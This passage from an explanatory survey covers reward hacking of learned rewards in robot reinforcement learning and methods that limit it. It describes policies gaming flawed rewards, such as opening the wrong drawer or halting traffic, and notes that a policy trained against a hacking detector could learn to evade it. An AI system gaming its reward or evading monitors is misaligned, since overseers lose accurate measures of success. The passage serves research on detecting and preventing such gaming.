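A learned reward has to be checked against a separate measure of success. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy was trained only on a vision-language model's yes-or-no judgments, and its predicted reward kept rising although it never completed the task. A second curve showing true success made the problem obvious.

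In the drawer experiments, training on ordinary Robometer scores raised the average score by 0.137, and training on the re-rendered version raised it by 0.127. The two score curves would look much alike, but only the ordinary scores made wrong-object failures much more common. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring training with outcome measures that don't depend on the reward. The size of the effect also depends on which outcomes are counted. Under ordinary scores, wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points, but the increase was 15.7 points when successful rollouts that opened the upper drawer further were also counted.

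On a real robot, a person usually has to supply the independent measure by watching a sample of rollouts. A small sample can reveal a new kind of failure but is poor at measuring a change in the failure rate. If a failure occurs in 5% of rollouts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including it at least once. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 200 rollouts from before training and another 200 from after. Watching some of the highest-scoring rollouts also helps, since training favours whatever they have in common, but these should not count towards the failure rate. The reviewer also needs a better view than the reward model has, or both may make the same mistake, such as classifying a hand in front of an object as a grasp.

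Another approach is to look for unusual behaviour automatically. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested a detector that tries to identify harmful policies by comparing them with a trusted policy, one that people had found acceptable. At regular intervals in a rollout, the detector compares the probabilities that the trusted policy and the policy being tested assign to each action. It then combines the differences into one score, using their average or range. The table gives the AUROC for telling problematic policies from acceptable ones, where an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

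| Simulated task and flaw in the reward | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging traffic, average speed instead of commute time | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Epidemic response, political cost left out | 0.595 | 0.881 |

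Each detector did poorly on at least one task, and nobody could have known in advance which to use. Each figure also comes from only 10 to 23 policies, and the researchers wrote the faulty rewards by hand. Detectors would be useful partly because behaviour can change abruptly as networks get larger. In the merging task, small networks learned to let cars join the motorway smoothly, but larger ones raised the average speed by stopping the joining cars altogether. Nobody could have predicted this change from the trend among the smaller networks.

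A policy can also differ from the trusted one because it is better. In the drawer task, policies trained on Robometer ended about as far in KL distance from the initial policy as policies trained on rewards that did not increase wrong-object failures. A detector based on that distance alone could not have distinguished the two groups.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a broader monitor that checks for six categories of reward hacking during training and records episodes with less than 2% overhead. It was tested in 15 environments, made up of games, grid worlds and simulated control tasks, and three of the 15 were built to provoke hacking. These environments are simpler than a camera-based robot task.

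Pan and colleagues suggest that a designer could add a detector to the training objective to remove the behaviour it flags. They warn that training would then also optimise the policy against the detector, so the policy could learn to avoid detection without giving up the behaviour.

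## What limits the exploitation of a flawed reward?

The best response to a known flaw is to repair the reward, as Luo and colleagues did with their re-rendered videos. A designer who can't repair the reward, or doesn't know what is wrong with it, can still make the flaw harder to exploit. VICE and positive-unlabelled learning do this by retraining the reward as the policy changes. Most other methods keep the reward model as it is and change how its scores are used, how far training goes, or which experience the agent learns from.

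### Accepting only high scores

A designer can limit exploitation by raising the score a rollout needs to count as a success. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot policy that practises partly inside a world model. In each round, the world model generates 500 imagined rollouts per task, a vision-language model (VLM) judges them, and the policy trains on those the VLM accepts. When the VLM answered only yes or no, its judgments of 40 rollouts compared with human labels as follows:

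| Human label | VLM accepted | VLM rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

Of the 23 rollouts the VLM accepted, 35% were failures. Guo and colleagues therefore accept a rollout only if the VLM gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report far fewer false positives. A stricter threshold can't recover the seven successes the VLM missed and may reject more, but this matters little here because the world model can always produce more rollouts.

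After two rounds, average success on five real-robot tasks had risen from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy trained only on its own successful real rollouts. The filtered imagined rollouts therefore helped, but this comparison does not show how much the threshold contributed. The world model also had to be accurate, because no threshold can catch a failure that looks like a success on video. A version trained only on expert recordings showed a success in 11 of 20 interactions that had really failed. Adding the policy's own rollouts to its training data reduced this to 1 in 20.

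Hugging Face's robot-learning library can also apply a threshold to Robometer's success probability at the last frame to produce a yes-or-no reward, according to the *LeRobot documentation*. This method relies on real successes scoring higher than failures. In the drawer task, however, Robometer's usual threshold of 0.6 accepted a larger share of wrong-object failures than of successes. Raising the threshold could have made this worse, because wrong-object failures got most of the top scores in the second drawer layout.

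Huang and colleagues combined a threshold with two other restrictions. They set the threshold $\hat q$ using examples of real successes, so that a chosen share of them pass. The agent gets the reward for an instruction only once, however long its score stays high. They also subtract $f(l)$, the fraction of time steps at which instruction $l$ appeared fulfilled in the previous policy's rollouts:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{score} \ge \hat q] - f(l),\ 0\big)$$

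If "climb the ladder" appears fulfilled 40% of the time, it earns a reward of 0.6, while an instruction that appears fulfilled 2% of the time earns 0.98. This assumes that a signal that fires very often is probably wrong. The table shows scores in the three games described earlier for one of the two reward models.

| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Grid world | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
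| Learned reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Learned reward, once, above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| The same, minus $f(l)$ | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Exploration bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Exploration bonus and learned reward | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Exploration bonus and learned reward with all restrictions | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In the grid world, the restrictions removed most of the damage, but the agent did barely better than with the exploration bonus alone. *Montezuma's Revenge* was the only environment where the learned reward added much. In Crafter it remained harmful, and subtracting $f(l)$ lowered the score. A frequent signal may be wrong, but it may also reflect something the agent should do often, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases.

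### Scoring disagreement pessimistically

A threshold relies on one model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong. An ensemble is a group of reward models fitted to the same data from different starting weights. Pessimistic scoring sets the agent's reward to the lowest score in the group, or to the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

In the earlier example with an inside and an outside room, averaging five networks' scores was enough to offset one network's mistaken score of 3 for an outside square. If two of the five had made the same mistake, the average would have been 1.2, more than the reward of 1 for staying inside, and the agent would have gone outside. Using the lowest score instead of the average would have kept the agent inside, because the lowest score for that square would still have been 0.

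Luo and colleagues cite 2024 work by Coste and colleagues on this kind of conservative training with ensembles. There is little evidence from robot control. The goal-proximity reward described earlier included a penalty for disagreement among five networks, but the penalty helped only a little on average. Pessimism relies on the models disagreeing wherever they are wrong, which fails when they all learned from the same misleading examples. Using the lowest score also penalises good behaviour that just one network fails to recognise.

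### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer writes or fits a reward with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a robot should treat this stated reward as evidence about the intended one, and should trust it only as far as those situations go. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. Let $w$ be the weights of a possible intended reward, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training. Then

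$$P(w \mid \text{stated reward}) \propto P(w)\,\frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have stated.

Suppose a robot drives to a target, and its stated reward is −1 for each square of dirt, −3 for each square of grass and 0 for anything else. The training map has two routes, one with four squares of dirt and one with two squares of grass. Under the stated reward, the robot takes the dirt route, which totals −4, rather than the grass route, which totals −6.

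The robot first considers whether grass is worth −3 or −1. For simplicity, suppose the designer could have stated one of two rewards, each favouring a different route, and that $\beta = 1$. If grass is worth −3, the dirt route is better by 2, and the designer would favour it with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. If grass is worth −1, the dirt route is worse by 2, and the probability is 0.12. Since the stated reward favours the dirt route, a robot that started from even odds should now be 88% sure that grass is worth −3.

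The training map has no red squares. Suppose each red square might be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. None of these values changes either training route, so the stated reward provides no evidence about which is correct, and all three remain equally likely. The robot then enters a new area with two routes.

| Route | Red worth −10 | Red worth 0 | Red worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
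|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dirt squares, two red | −22 | −2 | 18 | −2 | −22 |
| Seven dirt squares | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that takes the stated reward literally drives over the red squares, and so does one that maximises the average. A cautious planner takes the detour because its worst case is better. This saves the robot if the red squares are lava, but misses a reward of 18 if they are gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method avoids good surprises as well as bad ones.

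The experiments used simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. In one version, 50 numbers described the appearance of each square, and the reward was a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. None of the examples showed lava, so the reward's value for lava was arbitrary. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because rewards that penalised it fitted the training behaviour as well as the stated reward did. The method did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and its output did not show that the square looked unusual. Success classifiers on real robots can fail in the same way.

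The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the intended one, and it solves many planning problems to compare them. The worst case depends on where zero is set, so rewards need a reference point. In the lava experiments, behaviour from the training map worked best as that reference. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes similar options. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes that the stated reward produces nearly optimal behaviour in training. The inference therefore relies on a false assumption if the robot was already opening the wrong drawer in training and the designer never noticed.

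### Staying close to the initial policy

A KL penalty relies on the reward being accurate near the policy's existing behaviour. By the reweighting rule described earlier, a stronger penalty makes every change smaller but doesn't alter which outcomes become more likely when optimisation is weak. In the drawer experiments, wrong-object failures increased with KL distance at every checkpoint, so gentler training only slowed the increase. The initial policy already made this mistake, so staying close to it offered little protection.

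*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the learned reward correlates with the intended one over the states and actions that the initial policy visits, and allows any difference elsewhere. It defines reward hacking as training on such a reward and ending with a policy that earns less of the intended reward than the initial policy did.

Their theory favours a penalty on the states and actions a policy visits, measured by the chi-squared divergence. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_\pi$ be the shares of time that the initial and new policies spend on each pair of state and action:

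$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1$$

Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the initial policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The intended reward then equals $\rho$ times the learned reward plus a remainder with variance $1-\rho^2$. The remainder can do only so much harm for a given shift in behaviour, which gives

$$J_I(\pi) \ge \rho\, J_L(\pi) - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

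Suppose the initial policy turns towards the top drawer at the first step in 1% of its 100-step episodes. A new policy always turns that way and otherwise acts as before. The usual KL penalty compares actions, and its average over the episode is $\ln(100)/100 = 0.046$, because 99 of the 100 steps are unchanged. But the robot now spends all its time in states it used to visit 1% of the time. Between the two policies' distributions of visited states and actions, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 99. If the correlation between the learned and true rewards is 0.9, the learned reward would have to rise by 4.8 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement in the true reward.

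Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated traffic, epidemic response and blood-sugar control, and on a chatbot. In all of these settings, penalising the states visited led to better performance on the intended goal than penalising actions. In some of them, every penalty on actions either failed to prevent reward hacking or allowed little improvement.

A penalty for moving away from the initial policy fails when the best policy is itself far from the initial one. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used four small grid worlds to test whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the initial policy and a policy that hacked the reward. With nearly deterministic policies and a chi-squared divergence penalty, such a weight existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of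 runs in the four worlds. They were promoting a rival method, but the obstacle is real, because any weight strong enough to prevent the hack may also prevent the improvement.

### Stopping before the intended reward falls

Stopping training early can also limit exploitation. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the intended return often rises at first and then falls. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which return increases. Training moves the point roughly in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. If the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90 degrees, the intended return also rises while the point is inside the solid.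 When the point reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lower the intended return.

Suppose the robot chooses once between opening the middle drawer, opening the top drawer and opening nothing. The intended reward is 1 for opening the middle drawer and 0 otherwise, and the initial policy opens nothing. Training first makes the robot open both drawers more often, until it always opens one of them. After that, the robot can open one drawer more often only by opening the other less often. The table shows the intended return under two learned rewards.

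| Learned rewards for middle, top and nothing | When the robot always opens a drawer | After full training |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.6 | 1 |

Karwowski and colleagues stop training as soon as the learned return rises too slowly for the distance moved:

$$\frac{J_L(\pi_{i+1}) - J_L(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR_L\rVert$$

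Here $\eta_i$ is the point for policy $\pi_i$, and $\theta$ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the learned and intended rewards. $MR_L$ is the learned reward without the part that no policy can influence, which in this example means subtracting the average. With $\theta = 67°$, the right-hand side is about 0.57 for both learned rewards. The learned return rises by 0.62 per unit of distance at first and by 0.07 once the robot is exchanging drawers, so training stops there in both cases. Stopping avoids losing 0.4 in intended return when the learned reward is (0.8, 0.9, 0.1), but forgoes a gain of 0.4 when it is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1).

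In 30,400 measurements on small random environments, the intended return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the designer's limit on the angle is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The points are also hard to estimate outside small environments. The rule guards only against a fall in the intended return, but failures can increase even while success rises, as wrong-object failures did when Luo and colleagues trained the whole drawer policy on Robometer's scores.

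### Rejecting harmful experience

Opryshko and colleagues look at single transitions instead of the whole policy. Their method wraps around an agent that stores its experience in a replay buffer, and it checks a new transition as follows:

1. Copy the agent's networks twice.
2. Train one copy for a while on the stored experience, and the other on the same experience plus the new transition.
3. Run both resulting policies and estimate their returns with the agent's current reward model and Q-function, held fixed.
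4. Store the new transition only if including it doesn't lower the estimate.

In one grid world, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell pays +5 whenever the agent steps on it. Collecting this bonus repeatedly moves the box down. Under the agent's current estimate, moving the box up is valuable, so the policy that has learned from the bonus scores lower and the agent discards the transition. The check needs to look more than one training step ahead. Comparing the policy before and after a single step was unreliable, because by the time the policy visibly changed, the estimate already favoured the bonus.

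In four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents hacked the reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the control tasks. Much of this success came from the clean data the method starts with. A reward model fitted to those data and then frozen, with no checking, matched the true-reward agent in five of the seven tasks. Without clean data, the full method did no better than an ordinary agent in the box task.

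For the grid worlds, the clean data came from versions with the flaw removed, so someone had to know what the flaw was. For the control tasks, random behaviour was enough because it rarely triggers the faulty bonus. If the starting data already contain the wrong reward, the agent learns to value it and the check does not catch it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. Data from the drawer robot's initial policy would have the same problem, since they include many wrong-object failures with high Robometer scores.

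### Asking people about the highest scores

All these methods rely on estimates of where the reward is wrong, but a person can often tell by looking. Singh and colleagues had a robot ask for help at fixed intervals as it practised. Each time, it showed a person the state that its success classifier had rated highest since the last question. The person said whether that state was a success, and the classifier trained on the answer before practice continued.

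The more usual approach is to ask about the states where the classifier is least certain. If the classifier gives a half-open middle drawer 0.5 and an open top drawer 0.95, this means asking about the middle drawer, even though the policy is heading for the top one because it scores higher. Singh and colleagues found that asking about uncertain states worked less well, since the aim is to remove the false positives a policy can exploit rather than to classify every state correctly.

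Using these questions and a version of VICE that reuses old experience, a real robot learned from camera images to push a mug onto a coaster, put a book on a shelf and drape a cloth over an object. Each run took 1 to 4 hours and 25 to 75 questions, so people labelled only about 0.1% of the robot's data. The method relies on the person judging the image correctly. A hand that only appears to grasp an object would fool both the person and the classifier. The person is also never asked about successes with low scores, so those false negatives aren't corrected.

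Recent robot systems mostly collect labels for whole rollouts. In *VLAW*, people mark each real rollout as a success or failure when they reset the robot, which gives 50 labels per task in each round. Guo and colleagues use the first round's labels to fine-tune the VLM that later judges the imagined rollouts. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* similarly trains a VLM on pairs built from a policy's own successes and failures, and the trained VLM detects subtle failures better than earlier progress models.

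Such labels cover mistakes the policy actually makes, which the manufactured failures in RoboReward's training data may not include. In *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that three leading robot reward models scored unsafe contact, poor execution and shortcuts that only looked like success too highly. They blame a shortage of recorded failures and call for collecting more, including hazardous ones. But labels from one policy become outdated as it changes, so someone has to keep supplying new ones.

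### The methods compared

| Method | Assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| High threshold | Successes score higher than failures | Accepts failures with top scores |
| One-time reward, discounted when frequent | Signals that fire often are usually wrong | Can discount behaviour the task needs often |
| Pessimistic ensemble | Reward models disagree where they are wrong | All the models share a mistake |
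| Inverse reward design | The stated reward works well in training | Avoids good surprises; misses lava already labelled as a target |
| KL penalty on actions | The reward is reliable near the initial policy | Only slows a failure the initial policy already shows |
| Penalty on states visited | Learned and intended rewards correlate on familiar states | Can block improvements that need unfamiliar states |
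| Early stopping | The designer can limit the angle between the rewards | Gives up 10% to 44% of the reward on average |
| Modification-considering value learning | The starting data are free of hacking | Accepts a hack that the agent already values |
| Questions about top-scoring states | The person can judge the image | A misleading view fools the person too |
| Labels for the policy's own rollouts | Future failures resemble labelled ones | Labels become outdated as the policy changes |
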